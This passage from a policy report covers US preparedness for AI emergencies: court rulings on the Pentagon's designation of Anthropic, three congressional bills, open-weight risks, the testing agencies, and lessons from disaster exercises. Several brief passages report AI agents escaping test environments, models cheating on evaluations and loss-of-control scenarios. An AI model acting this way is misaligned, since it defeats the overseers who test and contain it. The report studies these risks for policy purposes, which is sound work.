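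The case in California concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. The government's justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who is now building the incident-reporting process. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic had said officials would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

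The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. No one disputed the evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that had criticised them in the press. The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. It also found that the procurement law did not authorise a ban on contractors' unrelated business, and that nothing in the record showed which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

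The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington because the second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* follows the case. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation after weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job and that Hegseth had stayed within his authority.

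The rulings favored different sides, but there is little legal conflict between them because the courts applied different statutes. The Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic from purchases that the 2018 Act covers, even though the California court struck down the other designation and the wider boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

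The designation is of little use for stopping a dangerous AI system, because it only lets the government, as a buyer, stop using a product and keep it out of sensitive systems. Anthropic went on training models and released its strongest ones three months later, by which time officials had begun using Mythos. The California court's factual findings matter more in an emergency. They indicate that if Claude acted dangerously on a military network, only the Pentagon and its contractors could shut it down, so an order to Anthropic would achieve nothing.

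The cases also suggest how to write an emergency order that can survive a court challenge. Two of the three actions the California court reviewed came before the memo meant to justify them, and the public announcements called Anthropic "woke" and arrogant. Courts give officials considerable latitude on national security, as the Washington ruling confirms. An official with a dated technical finding and a limited order would be in a much stronger position before either court.

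### Three bills in Congress

Rozenshtein concluded from the June episode that Congress should decide when the government may switch a model off. Anthropic also wants officials to have that power, under a transparent process based on technical facts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would grant this power. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

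| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Who decides** | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce secretary, with the department's AI testing centre able to limit development |
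| **Standard** | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, and no unacceptable danger |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an earlier version in July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment. That version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. If the government can block models without setting binding standards, it can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw, but developers can't tell what will trigger a block, which was also a problem with Lutnick's letter.

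The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. But if officials do nothing, a company can currently release its model, whereas under the Act it would have to wait.

A firm deadline for decisions is therefore most important in this bill. Hashim and colleagues describe neither deadlines for individual decisions nor appeals in any of the three bills. Unless a bill provided otherwise, a developer could ask a federal court to set aside a final order, but the order would normally stay in force until a judge suspended it. A developer planning to launch next month would want a faster route, such as a security-cleared review panel that had to rule within days.

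The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest of the three bills and is the only one with a Republican backer. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, so they might have examined OpenAI's models before the Hugging Face breach. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, which is the early step in Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders.

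Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, the main rules would start in July 2028. Open-weight models currently trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, so they could catch up two to four times before then. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halts. That power would have helped more than any other part of the act in the weekend scenario, but for the first year and a half, the secretary would have to use it without most of the testing system.

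All three bills also face a nearer deadline of 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends. Members would have to reintroduce any that have not passed by then.

### Open weights that people have already downloaded

Fable 5 became unavailable within hours because its weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled. An open-weight model can't be shut off this way, because each download is a complete copy that runs without any contact with the developer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Officials have no full list of who holds a copy, and a holder can rename the files or train the model further so that a search for the original would miss it.

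If Congress banned possession of such a model, American hosting sites would remove it, American cloud providers would refuse to run it, and law-abiding companies would delete their copies. This would help somewhat, because anyone who wants to run thousands of copies needs many chips. But the ban would not bind anyone abroad, and a criminal in the United States who already had a copy would have little reason to obey it. Export controls would help even less, since they generally do not cover published software and technology.

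An order can only work before a developer publishes a model's weights, and only if American courts can reach the developer. The MONITOR Act could keep an American company from posting dangerous weights, but it could not stop Z.ai from posting the next version of GLM in China. Anyone with an internet connection could then download it.

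## Agencies, staff and coordination

An order to withhold a model's weights has to reach the developer before the weights are public. Someone in government must therefore test the model early and report the result to an official who can act on it. The tester and the official usually work for different agencies.

### Who does what

Two documents from June 2026 divide up most of the work: the June order and NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Horizon, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government, covers both sets of assignments in its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

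| Body | Main job | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NSA** | Designates covered frontier models and helps companies protect their technology | Deep expertise in hacking | Works mostly in secret, with a classified budget |
| **CAISSI** | Tests models under voluntary agreements | Skilled AI testers who already work with the developers | Very small, with no power to act on its findings |
| **CISA** | Orders repairs in civilian agencies and helps infrastructure operators | Works with all 16 critical infrastructure sectors | Has lost about a third of its staff |
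| **Treasury** | Leads the clearinghouse for software flaws and co-leads the hacking benchmark | Close ties to banks | New to AI |
| **Energy Department laboratories** | Provide supercomputers and secure facilities | Nuclear, chemical and biological expertise | No role in the June order |
| **White House offices** | Coordinate the agencies | Access to the president | Small, with informal and shifting influence |

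Under the memorandum, the NSA's AI Security Center can help willing companies vet their staff and secure their data centres. This addresses Wasil and colleagues' theft scenario, in which a foreign state steals a model's weights, probably through an insider. The director of national intelligence leads intelligence collection on foreign AI, and the FBI investigates break-ins.

The Treasury had little to do with AI policy until April 2026. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks, and two months later his department was helping to design the hacking benchmark. Horizon expects different agencies to become prominent if the next dangerous ability is in biology. Those agencies might have to learn about frontier models during a crisis, as the Treasury did.

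Presidents have traditionally used the National Security Council to bring agencies together, but the June order gives it no role. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting, and agencies must consult it at nearly every step. The office has only a few dozen staff, and some of its AI specialists left in the weeks around the order. An official who learned of a runaway AI agent could reasonably report it to either the Council or the Office.

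CISA's duties have grown while its staff has shrunk, from about 3,400 people at the start of 2025 to roughly 2,400 a year later. By June 2026 it had its third acting director. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration has also forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million, or roughly a quarter. CISA can hire new analysts, but replacing officials who know the people running the country's power and water companies will take longer.

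### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISSI

The Biden administration created the testing centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and late that year it published the results of tests on one unreleased model from each company. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. NIST (2025) described CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. It became CAISSI after Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

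The mandate changed along with the name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations and concentrates on "demonstrable risks". The page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. CAISSI also examines foreign models for hidden weaknesses and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Opposing foreign regulation conflicts with the centre's evaluation work, because finding an American model dangerous gives foreign governments a reason to regulate it.

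The centre had three leaders in the first seven months of 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST director Arvind Raman then became acting head, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

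The centre continued testing throughout and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Executive Gov. Axios reported that the centre renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities when it added the three new developers that spring.

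On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the White House had reined in the centre. His article was the first news of the pause in the centre's public reports. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to two White House officials, asking them to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

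Since June, the US centre for AI safety has published assessments of three Chinese models and the October guidance on incidents. It has not published its reviews of unreleased American models, the models the government could still act on. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, is therefore too broad in stating that the centre has stopped publishing its research.

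Publication aside, the centre has had little influence on decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export-control order of 12 June, and Fall reportedly knew what the model could do. Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the tests mattered little. In this case the government had the technical information, but no procedure required anyone to use it.

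The centre is also short of money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a $10 million loan spread over two years brought its funding in 2026 to about $15 million. Its British counterpart, AISI, has about eight times the centre's regular budget, according to ABC News, and almost six times its funding with the loan included, according to Transformer. Both comparisons imply that AISI gets between $80 million and $90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff. Recent safety reports from OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding several weaknesses in their models and credit the American centre with none.

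A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the centre in law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most House budget rules allowed. Another draft bill would authorise $100 million. Establishing the centre in law would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish, and might make it easier to recruit people who want to know their jobs will still exist in two years.

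In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the planned move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

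Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Supporters think that being closer to the president could get the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The events of June support closer contact, since testers can't help officials who don't hear from them. But the centre could have that contact and keep control of its findings by sending officials a dated written assessment before they decide what to do, and giving Congress a copy.

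### Choosing the main evaluator

Officials have considered giving the testing to other agencies. In spring 2026 the national cyber director's office discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Kratsios suggested in 2025 that the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies could evaluate whether models help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth.

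Each of these bodies has part of the needed expertise. The NSA knows hacking, and the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia know which steps in making a weapon are hard. CAISI's staff know how to get a model's best performance and detect when it cheats. A good biology test needs both weapons expertise and skill with models, because a weapons scientist who is poor at using the model may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

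Industry trust is a reason to keep testing at CAISI, the civilian centre. Developers have voluntarily given it unreleased models for two years, and OpenAI and others have argued publicly that evaluation should stay in a civilian agency. A company with customers in Europe or Asia has a commercial reason to be wary of the NSA, which spies on foreign networks and might prefer to keep a newly discovered flaw for its own use. But a tester that depends on companies' goodwill may hesitate to report bad news about them.

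Some tests rely on classified knowledge of weapons or intelligence methods. The NSA and the laboratories are better suited to run these, because CAISI's mandate to lead covers only unclassified work. The laboratories already have suitable buildings and cleared staff, since their supercomputers were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

In principle, the public can hold a civilian centre to account more easily than the NSA. The laboratories fall between the two, because contractors run them and their scientists publish a lot of unclassified research. But the pause in June shows that a civilian agency can also stop publishing when the White House tells it to. To prevent this, Congress would have to require publication, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker.

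On balance, CAISSI is the best choice as main evaluator and first contact for companies, with the NSA and the national laboratories running the classified tests. This is close to what Budd requested, and CAISSI already oversees a group of agencies that test models for national security risks. But if Congress leaves CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, a national laboratory would be the safer choice, because it already has the people and equipment to test several models at once.

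Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, proposes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that Sandia or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute help the government and AI companies agree on what to measure. He also wants civil society groups to nominate their own representative, because companies and intelligence officials may overlook some harms, such as those to children.

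### Bringing in outside experts

Even a well-funded testing centre would need help in a large emergency. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, studies surge capacity, the ability to bring outside experts into government within days of a crisis.

The report describes seven crises that are plausible within two to five years. In one, an attacker remotely triggers a hidden weakness in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure. In another, a military AI system misidentifies something and sets off an accidental escalation. Others involve AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, or an AI agent that escapes and spreads across networks. Each crisis needs different specialists, and the report sorts the relevant skills into eight groups, from testing models to tracing corrupted data.

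The report recommends a larger permanent staff and a way to borrow experts at short notice. Matching AI companies' pay for hundreds of permanent specialists would be very expensive, and federal pay limits probably rule it out. The specialists' knowledge would also go out of date once they stopped working on the newest models.

Borrowing experts currently takes too long. Even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material takes from six months to over a year. By the time an expert recruited to deal with a dangerous closed model starts work, anyone might be able to download an equally capable open-weight model.

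Each of the three most promising hiring routes also excludes useful people or work:

- **Intergovernmental Personnel Act:** an agency can share the cost of a borrowed employee with a university or nonprofit, but not with a company, so this route misses the staff of frontier developers.
- **Expert or consultant appointments:** an agency can hire from companies, but these appointees may not do work that regular employees already do. An agency with a few model testers might therefore be unable to bring in consultants for more of the same testing.
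- **Schedule A:** an agency can assign a wider range of work, but it has no way to share the cost with the expert's employer, and the pay is far below what AI companies offer.

Only US citizens can get the security clearances, which rules out many AI researchers working in the country. Past drug use may disqualify some candidates or discourage them from applying. Many experts also hold shares or options in AI companies and would not want to sell them for a few weeks of public service. Their employers may refuse to release them, because AI companies most need their best security staff during a crisis.

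The surge-capacity report recommends that agencies list the AI specialists they already have and that contractors keep experts on retainer for immediate work. It also recommends that Congress or the government's personnel office create a new hiring route. Agencies would speed up clearances, for example by accepting one another's checks, and recruit managers who can judge technical applicants.

The most ambitious recommendation is a national reserve corps. Its members would get security clearances in advance, train together and keep their ordinary jobs until an emergency. Like military reservists, they would have pay and job protection while serving. The slowest steps would happen before an emergency, when delay does little harm. According to the report, the corps is the only measure that might be enough by itself.

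A reserve would still have to deal with conflicts of interest. The people who best understand a misbehaving model work for its developer, which has the most to lose from a frank account. Engineers from a rival company would be more sceptical but could learn trade secrets. The government could ask the developer's engineers to explain the system and have reservists from universities and nonprofits check that explanation.

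### The reserve and Tech Force

The administration adopted part of this idea in June 2026. NSPM-11 directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civilian workforce, to create an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Horizon describes it as a vetted pool of outside AI experts whom the government can call on when needed. As of that month, OPM had been assigned to create the reserve, but it had no members. Its usefulness will depend largely on whether members get their security clearances before a crisis. If they don't, officials will be spared the search for experts but will still have to wait for clearances, which take up most of the delay.

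Tech Force is further along, but it has a different purpose. OPM launched it in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year posts in federal agencies. The June order directs OPM to hire more cybersecurity specialists through it. These recruits could help CISA rebuild or give a small agency its first AI engineer. Having them already in place when an emergency began would be valuable, but Tech Force can't supply a hundred more people the following week.

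Horizon has started the AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place experienced specialists in federal offices quickly. Horizon has an obvious interest in presenting the shortage as urgent, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy reached a similar conclusion after interviewing people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits.

### The White House task force

Trump put four officials in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The four answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The task force must consult consumers, public interest groups,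 religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

The task force has no budget or statutory powers, so it can act only through the agencies its members run. Kupor can speed up hiring for the reserve, for example, and Clayton can direct intelligence agencies to watch for foreign theft of model weights. None of its four members comes from Commerce, the Treasury, Homeland Security, Energy or the health department, which would do much of the work in an emergency. The task force can ask those departments to cooperate, but only the president can order them to.

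Ferguson's two roles are hard to reconcile. His commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation METR over agents that escaped their test environments, but the task force wants companies to report such escapes promptly. A company's lawyers may assume that whatever it tells the task force will reach Ferguson's investigators. Investigating METR could also make outside evaluators more reluctant to take on dangerous tests.

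The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold reports that this started the 120-day period, which would put the deadline at 12 February 2027. If it started with Trump's announcement on 4 October, the deadline is 1 February.

At the same meeting, members commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". These subjects are well chosen, because the June order deals only with hacking. The choice of advisers is less reassuring, because the council's co-chair, David Sacks, reportedly helped delay the June order, and its members include Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use. They know the industry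 well, but they also have an interest in how serious the risks appear in the report.

According to Stan, the leaders divided the other work, with Clayton and Cairncross running a working group on the September accord with AI companies and Michael building the incident-reporting system.

Nguyen expects Clayton to encourage the companies to form a self-regulatory organisation that would set safety standards and rules for responding to incidents. Clayton knows this model because, as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, he oversaw the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices stockbrokers. That body has thousands of members and includes public-interest directors on its board. It can fine brokers or expel them from the business because federal law requires most of them to belong and a government regulator backs it. Six AI companies with a voluntary agreement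 have neither, so a member that disliked a ruling could leave. Nguyen would add banks, hospitals and public-interest groups as members, which would make the organisation more representative but give it no power over a company that left.

The task force could do more to reduce confusion within the government by recommending one lead agency for each kind of AI emergency and a single phone number for companies to call. Trump could put both recommendations into effect without Congress, since he already directs the departments that would have to respond.

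## Whether preparing is worth the cost

A larger testing centre, a reserve of cleared experts and faster repairs in small hospitals would all cost money that Congress could spend on something else. The case for spending it has four premises: AI could plausibly do serious harm to the public, preparation takes longer than the warning will allow, preparation reduces the harm, and it costs little compared with what it saves.

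*Radical Optionality*, published by LawAI, makes a case for preparing that rests on weaker assumptions. It assumes a real possibility that AI will change society within ten years as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and deep uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do. It also assumes that a technology with so many military and civilian uses will eventually need some government oversight. It therefore favours building capacities now that would help in a broad range of scenarios. The argument doesn't depend on a particular forecast, but the danger must still be more than a bare possibility.

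### Whether serious harm is plausible

Harms far short of human extinction, such as hackers closing hospitals in several states or an epidemic killing ten thousand people, would justify a good deal of preparation. In September 2026 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press, but that remark concerned extinction, and he announced the task force within three weeks.

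A more careful sceptic would say the worst scenarios are speculative. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) partly agree in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and found it robust for AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities. But the evidence for dangers that depend on future capabilities came from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. They also judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently.

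Events in 2026 have since made the danger from hacking hard to dismiss as speculation. They also showed that models can escape a test, though the known damage was small. The evidence on biological dangers is still limited.

Wasil and colleagues reply that a threat to national security deserves a plan even if it is only plausible. They add that scientists may not agree about the dangers of AI until an emergency is close. This is a good reason to have someone in government study the problem and write a plan. But a severe solar storm is plausible too, and plausibility doesn't help officials decide how much to spend on each danger. To justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year, they need at least a rough idea of how likely the harm is.

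### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but they think this will take decades because someone first has to turn a new method into a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work.

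One view is that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust as its effects appear. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, largely because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines to benefit from it. Mistakes also slow adoption where safety matters. A program for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, its use accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours.

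That argument is reasonable for jobs but works less well for attacks, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that attackers do not have to wait for slow organisational adoption. Their confidence about misuse comes from the history of computer security. Automated tools have long found software flaws at a scale no human could match, but defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so the tools ended up helping defence. They concede that in the early years of the internet 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk.

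They differ more sharply from Wasil and colleagues on loss of control, because they regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without a technical breakthrough. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is sound, because how slowly businesses adopt a model does not affect whether it will break out of its developer's test.

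Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose restrictions. They consider a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens companies not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The export-control order against Anthropic arguably met all three criteria. They want more repair of hospital software and more screening of DNA orders, which do not meet all three. They call this approach resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They also think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time if officials do it well.

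Their view therefore counts against emergency bans and licences but supports much of the rest of preparedness. They are less alarmed than Wasil and colleagues about how much remains to be done. In a set of slides, Narayanan sums up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." That is hard to reconcile with their own complaint in May that the government's record on resilience was underwhelming, or with CISA's staff losses.

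### Whether the government can wait

Officials could accept that the danger is plausible and still prefer to wait until they understand it better. But AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which they may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

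Waiting is risky because many useful measures take longer to put in place than the warning is likely to allow. Open-weight models may catch up in hacking within four to seven months, and a high-level security clearance or a new vaccine can take longer than that. CNAS accepts that policy cannot rest only on "speculative fears" but calls a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks.

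At least one early measure has become outdated, because the computing threshold in the 2023 reporting rule is a poor guide to the danger from AI agents. Planners can also prepare for the wrong emergency. Wasil and colleagues, for example, gave little space to AI-assisted hacking in 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls incident response necessary but acknowledges that unknown incidents are difficult to prepare for.

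How much harm an early mistake does depends on how easily officials can reverse it. If the president names the wrong agency to lead the response to an AI emergency, he can name another the next day. A licensing law is much harder to undo once companies and regulators have adapted to it. Officials can therefore start now on work that takes a long time and would help in many emergencies, such as giving experts security clearances, repairing hospital systems and keeping spare capacity to make vaccines. They can leave the technical details of containment until they know more about the AI systems they would have to contain.

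### Returns on disaster spending

Preparing early is worthwhile only if the preparation works. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on whether most resilience measures are effective against harms from AI, so the best available evidence comes from other kinds of disaster.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending, disaster damage and presidential votes in about 3,100 US counties for elections from 1988 to 2004. They tested whether a county suffered less damage after the government spent more on preparedness there during the previous two election cycles. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for nationwide changes from one election to the next.

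A 1% increase in preparedness spending went with about 0.105% less damage. This was a good return because damage was so much larger than spending. The extra 1% cost $6.7 million and prevented an estimated $49.4 million of damage in one four-year cycle:

$49.4 million / $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 saved for each dollar spent.

Preparedness projects also last beyond one cycle. Assuming 4% annual interest and 6% annual depreciation, Healy and Malhotra estimate a total benefit of about $15 per dollar spent. This estimate is quite uncertain, since the standard error they report implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single cycle. It is also an average, so the next dollar will buy less if the government has already paid for the most urgent projects.

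The type of spending matters for AI. Healy and Malhotra's preparedness category includes flood control and other physical protection. When they looked separately at spending meant to improve disaster response, such as training and contingency planning, they detected no effect on damage. The AI exercises and emergency plans that agencies have begun to develop resemble this second kind.

Planning may still be useful. The study's estimate for it was very imprecise, and the study measured damage to property and crops, whereas a well-trained rescue crew mostly saves lives. But the $15 figure doesn't support holding a tabletop exercise. It gives somewhat better support to software repairs and DNA screening, which, like flood control, are already in place when the emergency begins. Even this comparison is loose, because floods return to the same places and engineers understand them far better than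 anyone understands frontier models.

The voting results help to explain why governments might neglect preparation that is worth its cost. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained an estimated 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, but preparedness spending produced no measurable gain. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports later research that found a similar split for 1985 to 2010, with 97% going to relief and 3% to preparedness.

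Public opinion may be less fixed than these results suggest. According to the research that WashU describes, opposition to preparedness spending comes from a lack of information about its advantages. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public interest. In either case, weak public demand for AI preparedness is poor evidence against its value.

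### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, a year before Hurricane Katrina, as many as 300 officials spent eight days planning for a fictional hurricane striking New Orleans. Louisiana had asked FEMA for the exercise in August 2000, after a near miss from a hurricane in 1998. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, describes the scenario, in which a Category 3 storm named Hurricane Pam put most of the city under 10 to 20 feet of water, more than a million people evacuated, and as many as 60,000 died.

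FEMA had cut the budget, so the state left out two critical subjects, evacuation before the storm and the possibility that the levees would break. The organisers also postponed a follow-up session due in September 2004, and important workshops did not resume until late July 2005, about a month before Katrina struck on 29 August and the levees broke.

The exercise did some good. The Louisiana National Guard used what it learned about distributing food and water, and the state health department used ideas from the exercise for assessing rescued people. State and local officials argued that this reduced the harm, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). They may be right, though they had an interest in saying so.

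The difference between the 60,000 deaths in the Hurricane Pam exercise's scenario and Katrina's toll of fewer than 2,000 doesn't measure the exercise's benefit. Katrina passed about 15 miles east of New Orleans, and most residents had already left under evacuation plans that the exercise hadn't covered.

In 2004, when the Department of Homeland Security was focused on terrorism, only two of more than 200 homeland security exercises dealt with hurricanes (PBS, 2006). Officials planning for AI emergencies could make a similar mistake by rehearsing only attacks on AI systems, or by leaving out containment because it is the hardest part to simulate.

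### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019 the federal health department, HHS, rehearsed a flu pandemic over four days with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, a new strain from China was expected to make 110 million Americans ill.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no mechanism for assigning tasks to other departments. HHS also lacked the more than $10 billion it would immediately need for vaccines and supplies. The country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines. HHS and FEMA used different information systems, and each sent its own briefings to the National Security Council, so participants were unsure which briefings were official.

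The report's opening message is dated 9 December 2019. Three weeks later, on 30 December, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned of the outbreak that became COVID-19, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2022).

The exercise identified several real weaknesses but did not provide the money or factories needed to fix them. HuffPost, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the administration did little about many of the lessons. Even a determined administration could hardly have built up mask production in three weeks. At least one obstacle identified in the exercise was also misjudged. FEMA's disaster fund was expected to be probably unavailable for a pandemic, but Trump opened it in March 2020.

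This experience supports rehearsing AI emergencies early enough for Congress to act on the results. It does not show how much harm better preparation would have prevented, because no one can observe how the pandemic would have gone with it. The finding about leadership may apply best to AI emergencies, since it concerned relations between departments and had little to do with the virus, and the AI task force has the same leadership weakness.

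### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 computer problem is harder to interpret because the expected disaster never came. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could mistake 2000 for 1900. The Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem, and few serious failures followed.

That outcome could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger was exaggerated. Sceptics noted that countries such as Italy started late, spent much less and also had little trouble. Defenders replied that those countries depended less on old computer systems and benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. Both sides are probably partly right, since engineers fixed real faults but some of the spending was unnecessary.

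The episode does show that thousands of organisations can repair their systems in time when they all face the same deadline. But they knew the exact date years in advance, and an engineer could reproduce the fault by setting a test machine's clock forward. Defenders can test for a known software flaw in a similar way, but they have no equivalent test for an AI system that nobody has built yet.

If AI preparation succeeds, the public will see the same ambiguous result. Officials could reduce the ambiguity by planning a comparison from the start. For instance, CISA could randomly choose small hospitals to receive help with repairs this year and help the others next year, then compare how many in each group suffered serious attacks before the second group received help.

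### The pandemic office as a model

After COVID-19, Congress tried to fix some of the problems that Crimson Contagion had exposed. The PREVENT Pandemics Act, passed in December 2022, created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy inside the Executive Office of the President. In the Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, Akash Wasil recommends adapting its design for AI.

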